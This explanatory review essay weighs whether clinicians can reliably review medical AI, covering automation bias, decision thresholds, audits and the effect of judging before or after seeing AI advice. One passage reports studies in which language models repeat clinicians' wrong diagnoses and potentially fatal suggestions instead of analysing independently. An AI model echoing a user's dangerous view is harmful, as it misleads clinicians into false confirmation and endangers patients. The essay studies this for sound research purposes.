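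Why a doctor accepted a wrong answer makes little difference to the patient, but it matters more for choosing a remedy. If doctors accept wrong answers because they trust machines, warnings about AI might help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later paper from the same group, tests a behavioural nudge. If any plausible wrong opinion has the same effect, hospitals need protections against bad second opinions in general. A widely used model can also spread an error further than a consultant who misleads a few colleagues, because it can give the same wrong advice in thousands of hospitals.

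Other experiments give very different estimates of how easily wrong advice sways clinicians. In a simulated mammography study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of even very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) found more resistance. In that study, 46 physicians in dermatology answered questions alone, then saw an LLM's answer with its sources, and then decided. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When physicians had been right and the LLM was wrong, they kept their own answer in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%). Chanda and colleagues point out that this figure would have been closer to zero if the physicians had deferred indiscriminately. However, these physicians had committed to an answer before seeing the LLM's, while those in the Pakistani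 trial could read the advice first.

In the pathology trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 of those 120, or one in ten, pathologists adopted the wrong answer in a way that met the study's strict definition of harm. Pathologists did worse with AI than without it in only 32 observations overall, or 0.6%, but that low figure owes much to the AI's accuracy. It is weaker evidence of how well pathologists would cope with a less accurate AI.

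### Whether review makes strong AI less accurate

A newer criticism starts from the AI's successes, and treats the "dominance trap" as a reason to take clinicians out of the loop.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) brought this idea to wide attention, though the trial is now dated. American physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine worked through written cases, some with GPT-4 and conventional resources, the others with conventional resources only. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, with a wide confidence interval of 2 to 30 points.

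Physicians with access to an LLM that diagnosed better than they did had hardly improved, and one explanation was that they may not have known how to use it. A later trial in Pakistan, which ended in May 2025, partly supports this. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, physicians with AI training scored 71.4% when they could consult an LLM and 42.6% when they couldn't, taking about the same time per case. But the LLM alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the assisted physicians.

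Later results follow the same broad pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a second trial by Goh's group, in which physicians using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer, and a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or the second opinion. Physicians working with AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone in either trial, or in the GPT-5 trial with kidney cases.

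In an August 2026 *JAMA* essay, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors said they think having people correct autonomous AI "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance", as reported in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical workflows by 2030. They cite the 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which physician-AI teams did no better than the AI alone. They also blame algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a computer's advice even after learning that it is more accurate, which they say is strongest among highly trained experts.

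Some of the comparisons that Emanuel and his co-authors cite favour the AI. OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty internists did so in 15.9%, but they saw only 302 of those cases. In another study, a Microsoft system gave the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulations, and that a few recent studies found that physicians matched or beat AI. Two of the four authors also have a commercial interest. Neal Khosla runs the AI company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

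Even if their results are accurate, most of these trials don't test clinician review as a safeguard. In the 2024 trial, GPT-4 was an optional reference tool. Physicians might ask it a poor question or never ask about the diagnosis, so they might never see its best answer. A reviewer, by contrast, starts with the AI's answer already on the screen. The trials are clear evidence that physicians got less out of the model than it could give, but only indirect evidence that they would make its answers worse if asked to approve them.

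Written cases also leave out what a clinician would learn at the bedside. But the older trials used models that are now well out of date, and stronger models are more likely to outperform their reviewers. The critics' claim is most convincing for narrow tasks in which the AI has all the information the clinician has.

Critics say clinicians accept too much bad advice and reject too much good advice, and the dermatology study found the same physicians doing both. They adopted the LLM's correct answer in only 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong, and they resisted its wrong answers at almost exactly the same rate. Training that only made them warier would probably have led them to reject more of the LLM's correct answers as well as more of its wrong ones.

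### Price's proposal to test AI without relying on clinicians

If clinicians are unreliable reviewers, regulators could stop assuming that their review works. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025), W. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that leaving final responsibility with the physician "poorly reflects the reality of modern medical technology and practice". Price thinks most clinicians lack the time or expertise to evaluate AI.

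As a modest first change, Price proposes that hospitals tell clinicians who stay in the loop what they are there to do. He says in an interview with Michigan Law that explaining results kindly to a patient is a different job from checking their accuracy. Hospitals would also train clinicians for the role and monitor how well the clinician and the AI perform together.

In the longer term, he wants regulators to evaluate some systems as independent tools. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, in The Regulatory Review, explains that developers would test how the AI performs with minimal clinician oversight, including in places with little medical expertise. After approval, experts would check random samples of its output to make sure it still worked as intended.

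*Clinician in the AI Loop*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, describes a tool that already reports normal chest X-rays by itself and removes them from radiologists' worklists. A person regularly audits a sample. The tool is made by Oxipit, a client of Hardian Health.

Suppose software reports 100,000 X-rays as normal, but 500 of them show disease. A radiologist who reviews every film, catches 40% of the errors and wrongly overrides 3% of the correct reports would find 200 of those patients, but would also call back about 2,985 healthy people. An audit of a random 5% would require only 5,000 readings and would include about 25 of the missed cases. Even if the auditor caught all of them, about 475 errors would go uncorrected. But the hospital could estimate from the audit that the error rate is roughly 0.3% to 0.7%, and use that estimate to decide whether to keep using the software. Reviewing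 every film would not reveal the error rate unless someone also found out what the reviewer missed.

Auditors can also miss the AI's errors, which is a serious difficulty for the proposal. If an auditor sees the AI's report and catches only 40% of its errors, the audit will find ten missed cases instead of 25 and put the error rate at 0.2%, making the software look more than twice as safe as it is. To avoid this, auditors would have to read the films without seeing the AI's answer, preferably in pairs, or the hospital would have to follow patients to find out who turned out to be ill. Both methods cost money, though far less than having every film read without the AI's answer.

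Results from one hospital may not apply to the next. *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price, 2026) cites a pneumonia detector that worked well where it was developed but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of the original hospital's surroundings. Each hospital would therefore need its own audit sample, and small or poorly funded ones may lack the staff to collect it. The paper also warns that AI errors often go unnoticed and that routine reporting does not capture worse performance for particular groups. An audit would have to look for such differences and include enough patients from each group to detect them.

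The proposal also conflicts with the World Medical Association's demand that a physician review every output. If no physician reviewed the output, new rules would have to make developers or hospitals accountable for the decision. Price's approach suits some tasks much better than others, because reporting a normal X-ray requires far less knowledge of the patient than deciding whether to prescribe a blood thinner.

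Another response is to improve the review. A commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* sets conditions similar to those of Sterz and colleagues, but adds time to assess the AI's outputs. Price would agree where clinicians remain involved, but hospitals find time the hardest condition to meet.

His strongest reply concerns places with no clinician to review the AI's results. An eye-screening tool that requires an ophthalmologist to confirm each result is of little use in a town without one. The alternative to unreviewed AI there may be no screening at all, and even a poor substitute for a specialist could find disease that nobody else was looking for.

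## The case that workflow design decides which errors are caught

Many researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, think the same doctor using the same model will catch more or fewer errors, and different ones, depending on how the work is arranged. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) call the display and sequencing of AI output "a critical aspect of interaction design" and add that its influence is poorly understood.

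Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an operator and an automatic alarm that watch the same process. Designers usually choose the setting that best balances detections and false alarms for the alarm alone. In the model, that setting doesn't give the best results for the operator and alarm together, because it interacts with how the operator monitors. By the same reasoning, a hospital could buy the sepsis model with the best test results, keep the recommended alert threshold, and still catch fewer cases than it would with a different one.

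*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) explains such effects by attention. In the experiments it reviews, complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for people's attention. For example, a doctor looking after five patients on a night shift while software reads the X-rays might focus on the work that only she can do and miss the software's mistake. Parasuraman and Manzey think automation bias depends on similar processes. Both problems affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and training and instructions don't prevent automation bias.

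Critics of clinician review can also cite those findings. But Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that the effects come from an interaction between the person, the situation and the automation, and a hospital can change the last two without changing the doctor. Such changes could affect which errors doctors catch by altering anchoring, attention, the effort of checking, and the threshold for calling something abnormal.

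### Anchoring and attention

Suppose an AI labels a chest X-ray as pneumonia. A doctor who reads the label first starts from pneumonia, looks for features that fit, and adjusts too little for contrary evidence. A doctor who has already written down "heart failure" starts from that diagnosis instead and may cling to it. Asking for the doctor's answer first therefore replaces one anchor with another. It should make doctors less likely to adopt the AI's errors, but also less likely to correct their own when the AI is right.

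Advice from a person can also anchor clinicians. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes an experiment in which radiologists and physicians in internal and emergency medicine judged chest X-rays with right or wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a radiologist. Wrong advice swayed them under both labels, and swayed the non-radiologists more. This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's reading of the Pakistani trial, that bad advice does harm whoever gives it. But the researchers point out that the timing differs, because physicians usually ask a colleague after they have reviewed the case themselves, and then discuss it. An automated system is harder to argue with, and its advice may prompt physicians to look for confirmation.

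Marks on an image may instead affect what the reader catches by directing her attention. A box draws her eyes, and she spends time judging what is inside it, which leaves less time for the rest of the image. She may also treat the unmarked areas as if the software had cleared them. If so, boxes should help her find marked lesions but make her miss more unmarked ones.

Eye-tracking evidence only partly supports this. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes that simulated an AI's output. When a box correctly marked a lesion, the radiologists looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner, but their gaze also covered about ten percentage points more of the lungs. In a mammography study the paper cites, AI support reduced gaze coverage of the breast.

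The radiologists also differed from one another. The simulated software had missed a lesion in 24 of the X-rays, and in 12 of those it had drawn no box. One radiologist found eight of those 12 lesions when reading without the software and only two when reading with it, while the other two radiologists did slightly better with it. Twelve images are too few for a firm estimate, but they show how an average could hide one reader who has stopped searching.

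Clinicians may miss an error even when they look in the right place. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes "looking-but-not-seeing", in which people open the information that shows the advice to be wrong and follow it anyway. A hospital that relied on logs of which records its doctors opened would count those cases as checked.

### The cost of checking

Clinicians may also fail to check because checking isn't worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) uses a cost-benefit framework from behavioural economics, in which a person weighs effort against likely gain when deciding whether to accept the AI's answer, verify it, or do the task alone.

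Suppose a check takes two minutes and finds half of the AI's errors. If the AI is wrong in one case in ten, the clinician spends 40 minutes for each error caught. If it is wrong in one case in 100, the same clinician, using the same screen, spends 400 minutes. Checking becomes less rewarding as the AI becomes more accurate. This would help explain the finding from earlier research, reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, that more accurate automation increases automation bias.

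The framework also suggests why explanations had often failed to reduce over-reliance in earlier experiments. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people have no new reason to check. An arrow pointing to a suspected fracture makes the AI's claim quick to verify, but three paragraphs on why a patient might have a rare metabolic disease probably don't. The arrow doesn't help with fractures the software missed, because a radiologist still has to search the whole image for those.

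### How a "normal" label changes the threshold

The remaining mechanism can affect even a clinician who is alert, unhurried and unbiased. It comes from signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker apply to reviewers.

*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) explains the theory with a memory test. People study 25 faces, then see those faces mixed with 25 new ones and say which are old. Old faces feel more familiar on average, but some new faces feel more familiar than some old ones, so each person has to choose a threshold, called the criterion, for how familiar a face must feel before they call it old. Recognising an old face is a hit, overlooking one is a miss, and calling a new face old is a false alarm.

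One of Wixted's hypothetical participants recognises 84% of the old faces and has false alarms on 16% of the new ones. Another recognises 98% but has false alarms on 50%. Their overall accuracy is 84% and 74% because the second has a lower threshold for calling a face old, but both can tell old faces from new equally well. The measure of this ability, *d*′ (d-prime), is about 2 for both. It is the distance between the averages for old and new faces, in standard deviations.

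In breast screening, the reader sees more or less suspicious images and decides which women to recall for further tests. A lower threshold finds more cancers and recalls more healthy women. As *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* explains, where to set it depends on which mistake does more harm. It also depends on *p*, the chance of cancer before the reader looks. The best rule is to recall a woman if

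likelihood ratio > (1 − *p*)/*p* × (harm of a needless recall ÷ harm of a missed cancer)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a woman with cancer is to have such an image than a healthy woman. The evidence has to be stronger when the cancer is rarer.

Suppose that 0.6% of women in a screening programme have cancer, so the odds against cancer, (1 − *p*)/*p*, are about 166 to 1. An AI labels some of the mammograms "normal", and only 0.05% of those women have cancer, so the odds against it are about 1,999 to 1. Someone reading a mammogram labelled "normal" should therefore want about twelve times as much evidence before recalling the woman.

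The table shows the effect on misses, assuming that a missed cancer is 60 times as bad as a needless recall and that the reader's *d*′ is 2.5. It covers 100,000 women whom the AI labels normal, 50 of whom have cancer.

| | Reader can't see the label | Reader sees the label and adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio needed for recall | 2.8 | 33 |
| Cancers found | 40 of 50 (80%) | 22 of 50 (44%) |
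| Healthy women recalled | about 4,900 (4.9%) | about 400 (0.4%) |

The label nearly halves the catch rate, even though the reader looks just as carefully and sees just as well. She misses 18 more cancers but recalls about 4,500 fewer healthy women, which is a net benefit under the assumed harms. So a missed AI error isn't always a sign of bias. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that automation bias seems strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. Some of that apparent bias may be a reasonable adjustment to the advice.

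The calculation assumes that the cancers the AI missed are as easy for the reader to see as any others. They are probably harder to see, so she would probably find fewer under either arrangement. A prevalence of 0.05% after a "normal" label is realistic. In the control group of a German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists found 25 cancers in 107,164 examinations that the AI had tagged as normal, or about 0.02%, and they will have missed some.

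If a hospital wants the reader to catch the AI's errors, it can hide the AI's label from her and accept the extra recalls, because it can't expect her to ignore a label she has seen.

When targets are rare, people need more evidence before they report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search and found that this threshold rose by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift. People's ability to tell targets from other items didn't reliably change, and professionals didn't differ reliably from novices. The size of the shift is less certain, because smaller studies found larger effects. Shifts were also larger when people were told after every trial whether they had been right, which clinicians seldom are. Most of the experiments used target rates of 2% to 5%, so they are weak evidence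 about what happens when the rate falls from 0.6% to 0.05%.

### What each mechanism predicts

The mechanisms lead to different expectations about the workflow.

| | Order | Placement | Alert volume | Display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anchoring** | AI-first raises agreement with right and wrong advice alike | A reader who can't see the AI's result catches more of its errors | No clear effect | A firm verdict sways people more than evidence without a verdict |
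| **Attention** | Searching before the marks appear protects unmarked lesions | People search less thoroughly in cases the AI has called low-risk | More alerts leave less attention for each, and for whatever has no alert | Marks improve detection where they are and worsen it elsewhere |
| **Cost of checking** | Answering first helps, because the clinician has already done the work | People check least where the AI is usually right | More alerts mean less time to check each | Explanations help only if they make checking quicker |
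| **Threshold** | No effect on the final decision | More misses among cases labelled normal, more false alarms among the rest | The share of true alerts matters, not the number | Only what the display reveals about the chance of disease matters |

The clearest test of the threshold account is to vary whether clinicians see the AI's result before or after making their own reading. An ideal reasoner who combines the two would reach the same conclusion in either order. If the order changes clinicians' final decisions, a rational threshold alone cannot explain them.

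False alarms help to show whether a reader has raised her threshold for recall or is paying less attention. If she has raised her threshold, she should find fewer cancers and also recall fewer healthy women. If she has stopped searching properly, her *d*′ will fall, and she will miss more cancers without the same reduction in recalls of healthy women.

The threshold account also predicts effects on cases the AI does not label normal. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* discusses using AI to remove very low-risk mammograms from radiologists' lists. If the AI removed 60% of the examinations in the example above, the cancer rate in the remainder would rise from 0.6% to about 1.4%. Radiologists would then need less than half as much evidence to recall a woman. They should find more of the cancers in the remaining examinations, but also recall more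 healthy women.

Workflow design would matter little if clinicians caught the same errors under every arrangement. It would also achieve less than its supporters hope if every gain in the catch rate came with a matching rise in overrides of correct AI output. The new design might then only have made clinicians more willing to override the AI, without helping them tell when it is wrong.

### Whether the effects are large enough, and survive in the clinic

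Sceptics can point to small effects in the design researchers' own experiments. Fogliato and colleagues tested 19 veterinary radiologists, who agreed with the AI on 91% of findings when they saw its output from the start and on 89% when they had to give their own answer first. For critical findings, the order made almost no difference. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) cites another experiment in which accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two orders. The two-point gap somewhat understates the effect, because 93% of the findings on Fogliato and colleagues' list were absent and both groups agreed with the AI on most of those.

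Attempts to fix the problem through design have also had a poor record. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* lists prompts to verify among the measures that had little success. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, most laboratory interventions against missing rare targets didn't work, although a burst of practice with many targets and full feedback seemed to help. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested adding fake targets in simulated breast screening to make cancers seem less rare. People found more targets, but in one experiment false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and people got no better at telling targets from non-targets.

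Laboratory results may not carry over to the clinic. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Even with these added, only about 1% of cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the added cases. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

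Evans and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to a shifted threshold, but this seems to be only part of the explanation. Under the simplest signal detection model, a threshold shift large enough to raise misses from 12% to 30% should have cut false alarms from 27% to about 10%, but they fell only to 20%. With 50 healthy cases, chance may account for some of the gap. The radiologists also knew in the laboratory that they were in a study, and may have searched harder there.

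Laboratory tests can therefore understate a design's effects as well as exaggerate them. In many of them, a far higher proportion of cases have the disease than in a clinic. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), for example, used equal numbers of women with and without cancer. If the ideal reader from the earlier example adjusted fully to that mix, she would recall almost anyone with a suspicious mark. The same "normal" label would then lower her catch rate only from 99.8% to 97%, compared with a fall from 80% to 44% in real screening.

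## Whether clinicians do better when they judge before seeing the AI's answer

If seeing the AI's answer makes clinicians more likely to repeat its mistakes, one remedy is to make them answer first. This is the most direct form of cognitive forcing. Fogliato and colleagues describe two milder forms, in which the software gives advice only on request or makes the user wait while the advice loads. In earlier experiments, cognitive forcing improved results and reduced reliance on AI, but people took longer to decide.

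Judging first may also make clinicians pass up more of the AI's correct answers. If it raises the catch rate by Δ*c* and the wrongful override rate by Δ*s*, it reduces the total number of errors only if

*e*Δ*c* > (1 − *e*)Δ*s*

If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, overall accuracy improves only if the share of its errors that clinicians catch rises more than nine times as much as the share of its correct answers that they override. Accuracy may therefore stay level or fall even though clinicians catch more of the AI's errors.

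### A test with a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether judging first helps when an AI gets steadily worse. In their experiment, 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Schlicker and colleagues call them physicians, but 37.5% were final-year medical students and only 23% were experienced doctors.

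Half the participants, the AI-first group, saw the AI's label before they heard each recording. The AI-second group listened, gave an answer and rated their confidence in it before seeing the label. They could then replay the recording and change their answer. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate when its developers validated it, but they had edited its answers so that it was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

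Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They did worse than the AI in the first block. In the later blocks they did better than the AI, so they were catching some of its errors, but their answers were less accurate than the AI-second group's unaided first answers. Those unaided answers didn't get significantly less accurate from block to block, so harder recordings are unlikely to explain the decline.

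Judging before seeing the AI's answer didn't help. Over the whole experiment, the group that judged first was about as accurate as the group that saw the AI's answer first. In the last block, the judge-first group caught 125 of 240 wrong labels (52%) and the AI-first group caught 155 (65%). These catch rates are also accuracy scores, because each question had only two possible answers and the AI was wrong every time. Anyone who had realised this could have caught every error by choosing the opposite label.

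In that block, the AI agreed with every wrong first answer from AI-second participants and disagreed with every right one, so it could not correct anybody. If the group's final score was lower than its unaided score, participants must have given up right answers they had already recorded.

The apparent advantage of seeing the AI first is less certain. The researchers had predicted the opposite, and their test found that the groups' accuracy changed differently over the four blocks (*p* = 0.037), which doesn't establish that it differed in the last block. Based on the published averages and spreads, a gap the size of the one in the last block would arise by chance about one time in eleven.

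The last block also differed from the others in the pictures shown with each recording, a trace of the sound wave and a chart of its pitches over time. In that block, the pictures belonged to a different recording. Schlicker and colleagues intended the mismatch as an extra clue that the system had broken down, but it means they can't tell how much of the final drop came from the AI's errors and how much from the mismatch. A participant who heard a murmur but saw a normal trace might have used the AI's label to decide between them.

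The mismatch also affected the AI-second group's unaided answers, but these were still reasonably accurate. The mismatch therefore doesn't seem to have stopped participants from forming a correct view, though it may have made them more willing to abandon it. Tiredness could also have contributed, because all participants went through the blocks in the same order.

Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) volunteered afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said so, ten in the AI-first group and eight in the AI-second group. The AI-second group had an extra clue, because they could compare their own answers with the AI's. Someone who is right about 75% of the time unaided would have disagreed with the AI on about three of the first ten sounds and seven or eight of the last ten. A computer could easily count those disagreements.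 Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers are better placed than busy doctors to detect this kind of failure.

### A trial with a mostly correct AI

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested both orders with a much better AI. They gave GPT-4 special instructions for working with doctors, and 70 American physicians used it on up to six written cases in an hour. The 27 physicians in the AI-first group pasted each case into the system and read its analysis before answering. The 43 in the AI-second group answered using ordinary references, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. Physicians in both groups could see a comparison of their reasoning with the AI's, question the system and revise their answers.

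The AI-first group scored 85% and the AI-second group 82%. The AI-second group's first answers, given without AI, scored 75%. The three-point gap between the groups could be due to chance, and the trial was designed to detect only a gap of about ten points. The AI-first group did 8.9 points better (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable decisions. This was one of several secondary outcomes, so it is weaker evidence than a main result would be.

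The AI's own score is 90% in the abstract but 87% in the results section. The discussion includes a median of 89.5%, so the 90% may be the rounded median and the 87% the mean. Both figures come from a sample of 30 AI answers and are higher than either group's score, although the differences weren't statistically significant.

If the AI is more accurate than the physicians, those who take more of its advice should usually score higher, which may be enough to explain why the AI-first group did slightly better. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show which order helps physicians catch more of them. It does show that the AI's advice could make decisions worse. In the AI-second group, scores for actionable decisions rose in 52 cases after physicians consulted the AI and fell in 12 (about 8% of the total).

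### How the clinician's answer changes the AI's

The AI can also anchor on the physician's answers. In the AI-second group, the system received those answers together with the case. It was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them, but the researchers suspected from the transcripts that it hadn't.

After the trial, the researchers checked whether seeing the physician's answers had influenced the AI's supposedly independent list. They used 58 encounters, 29 from each group, covering two of the six cases. In each encounter, they searched the AI's list for three diagnoses that an AI-second physician had given unaided. All three appeared in 48% of the lists from the AI-second group, where the AI had seen the physician's answers, and in 3% of those from the AI-first group, where it had not. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The sample is small, but the difference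 in diagnoses, 14 full matches against one, is too large to attribute to chance.

Suppose a doctor thinks a man with back pain has a kidney stone, when his aorta is actually leaking. Given only the case details, the AI might have listed the leaking aorta first. But if the doctor enters "kidney stone" before the AI answers and the AI repeats it, the doctor will think a second opinion has confirmed the diagnosis and will have less reason to reconsider it.

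Some of the same researchers studied this on a larger scale in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 difficult published cases. Each model analysed the case alone, then again with a simulated clinician's reasoning attached. When the researchers reran the cases from the earlier trial, showing the model the clinician's diagnoses raised the share of AI lists that contained at least three of them from 8% to 79%.

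When an expert clinician's list included the correct diagnosis, the models were 20 percentage points more likely to include it too, though some of that increase was probably copying. When the list lacked the correct diagnosis, the models were 5.4 points less likely to include it on average. This drop varied widely between models. It was about 30 points for OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older model, and almost zero for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

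The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Lopez and colleagues had the less competent clinician suggest next steps that doctors had rated for potential harm. GPT-4o repeated 78% of those that could lead to death, GPT-5 with high reasoning repeated 26%, and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%. Running each model 20 times and keeping only recommendations that appeared in more than half the runs reduced the average repetition rate for potentially fatal suggestions from 32% to 5%. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure also recovered accuracy in the three models they tried it on.

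A simpler precaution would be to run the AI on the case before the clinician enters an opinion, then hide the result until the clinician has answered. Everett and colleagues didn't test this arrangement. Their AI-second group got advice that was both later and less independent of the clinician's opinion, so the trial can't separate the effects of timing and independence. The heart-sound experiment avoids this problem because the researchers fixed the AI's answers in advance.

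### Studies that favour judging first

The older veterinary experiment by Fogliato and colleagues found only a two-point difference in overall agreement with the AI, but it looks more favourable to judging first when the results are split by whether the AI was right. On the findings with the most reliable reference answers, radiologists who judged first caught 66% of the AI's errors, compared with 62% for those who saw its output from the start. They also overrode 6% of its correct answers, compared with 4% for the other group.

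With those figures, judging first would reduce total errors only if the AI were wrong in more than a third of cases, and the AI in the experiment was wrong on about 6% of all findings. The differences are also small compared with their margins of error, since only eight radiologists judged first and 11 saw the AI from the start. Radiologists who judged first didn't take noticeably longer.

More recent support comes from *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which 153 primary care physicians each diagnosed skin conditions from 12 photographs. The AI was correct about 79% of the time. Some physicians saw only its answer and its confidence, and others also saw one of three kinds of explanation, including a paragraph written by an LLM. Within each group, some physicians made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, and others saw the answer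 first.

Judging before seeing the AI's answer made no difference to final accuracy. But among physicians who received LLM explanations, the share who got no case right when the AI was wrong was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the AI's answer first. Xu and colleagues call these physicians deferential. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of the version of the study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, Xu says that explanations shown first "produced particularly strong deference".

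That result is tentative. The 153 physicians were split among eight combinations of order and explanation, with about 19 in each, so a rise of 19 points represents three or four people. The measure of deference is also crude, because it counted physicians as deferential if they gave a wrong answer in every case where the AI was wrong. Each physician saw only two or three such cases, and physicians working unaided put the right answer first in only 11.5% of cases. At that accuracy, about three quarters of those who ignored the AI completely would still have counted as deferential. Random assignment makes the comparison between the two orders fair, but a larger trial would be needed to confirm the difference.

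The study also found that wrong advice did little harm to physicians who had judged first, but their low starting accuracy meant they had few correct answers to lose.

Evidence from outside medicine is consistent with this. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which trainee teachers were less susceptible to misleading AI advice when they made their own judgment first.

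In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later, the same experts judged the same images, this time with an AI's estimate beside them. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a common genetic test.

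In 38 of 560 AI-aided estimates (7%), an expert who had been right two weeks earlier gave a wrong answer that agreed with the AI's. In 29 others, the AI's correct estimate led an expert who had been wrong to give a correct answer. So more of these changes were harmful than helpful, although on average the AI brought the experts' estimates closer to the true percentage.

The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert had been wrong from the start, so it doesn't measure how often experts accepted wrong AI advice. Some of the 38 changes may also have had nothing to do with the AI. Experts judging the same image twice will sometimes land on different sides of 25%, and no group repeated the task without the AI to measure how often that happens. The study also didn't compare judging before seeing the AI's estimate with judging after. The experts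 had formed a view, but that was two weeks earlier, and they saw the AI's estimate before giving a new one.

Half of the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. These harmful switches were equally common with and without it, at 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. They seemed to be worse with the countdown, when the estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points rather than 19, but with so few cases the difference could be chance. There is stronger evidence that the countdown affected how experts weighed the AI's judgement across all estimates. Without it, they gave clearly more weight to their own earlier judgement than to the AI's, but with it they weighted the two almost equally. Clinicians may therefore most need an independent first judgement when they are hurried and have the least time to make one.

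### Forming a view and holding to it

| Study | How often the AI was wrong | Catch rate, AI-second and AI-first | Overall result, AI-second and AI-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlicker and colleagues, heart sounds | 10%, rising to 100% | 52% and 65% in the last block | No clear difference |
| Everett and colleagues, written cases | Not given; the AI scored 87–90% | Not measured | 82% and 85% |
| Fogliato and colleagues, animal X-rays | 6% of findings | 66% and 62% | 90% and 91% |
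| Xu and colleagues, skin photographs | About 21% | Not given; fewer deferential physicians in the AI-second group with LLM explanations | No clear difference |

The overall results hardly differ between the two orders, which isn't surprising when the AI is usually right. The catch rates are harder to reconcile, since judging first seems to have helped a little with the X-rays but not with the heart sounds. Judging first makes people form their own view, but they catch an error only if they keep that view when the AI contradicts it.

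Whether they should keep it depends on how accurate they believe the AI to be. Suppose a clinician is right on three quarters of yes-or-no questions, so the odds of being right are 3 to 1. For an AI that is right 96% of the time, the odds are 24 to 1. If their errors are independent, then when they disagree

odds that the AI is right = AI's odds ÷ clinician's odds = 24 ÷ 3 = 8 to 1

Participants in the heart-sound experiment were told that the AI was 96% accurate. Anyone who believed this had good reason to defer to the AI when they disagreed with it, even after carefully forming an independent view. By the third block, the AI was right only half the time, and the odds in a disagreement had become 3 to 1 in favour of this clinician's first answer. But participants had only been given the 96% figure. The physicians in the Pakistani trial with planted errors also had no warning that their AI's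 advice was unusually bad.

In a related explanation, Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants who judged first may have taken their growing number of disagreements with the AI as a sign that they were doing badly themselves. As the AI got worse, these participants became less confident in their first answers, although those answers were about as accurate as before. Their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI did.

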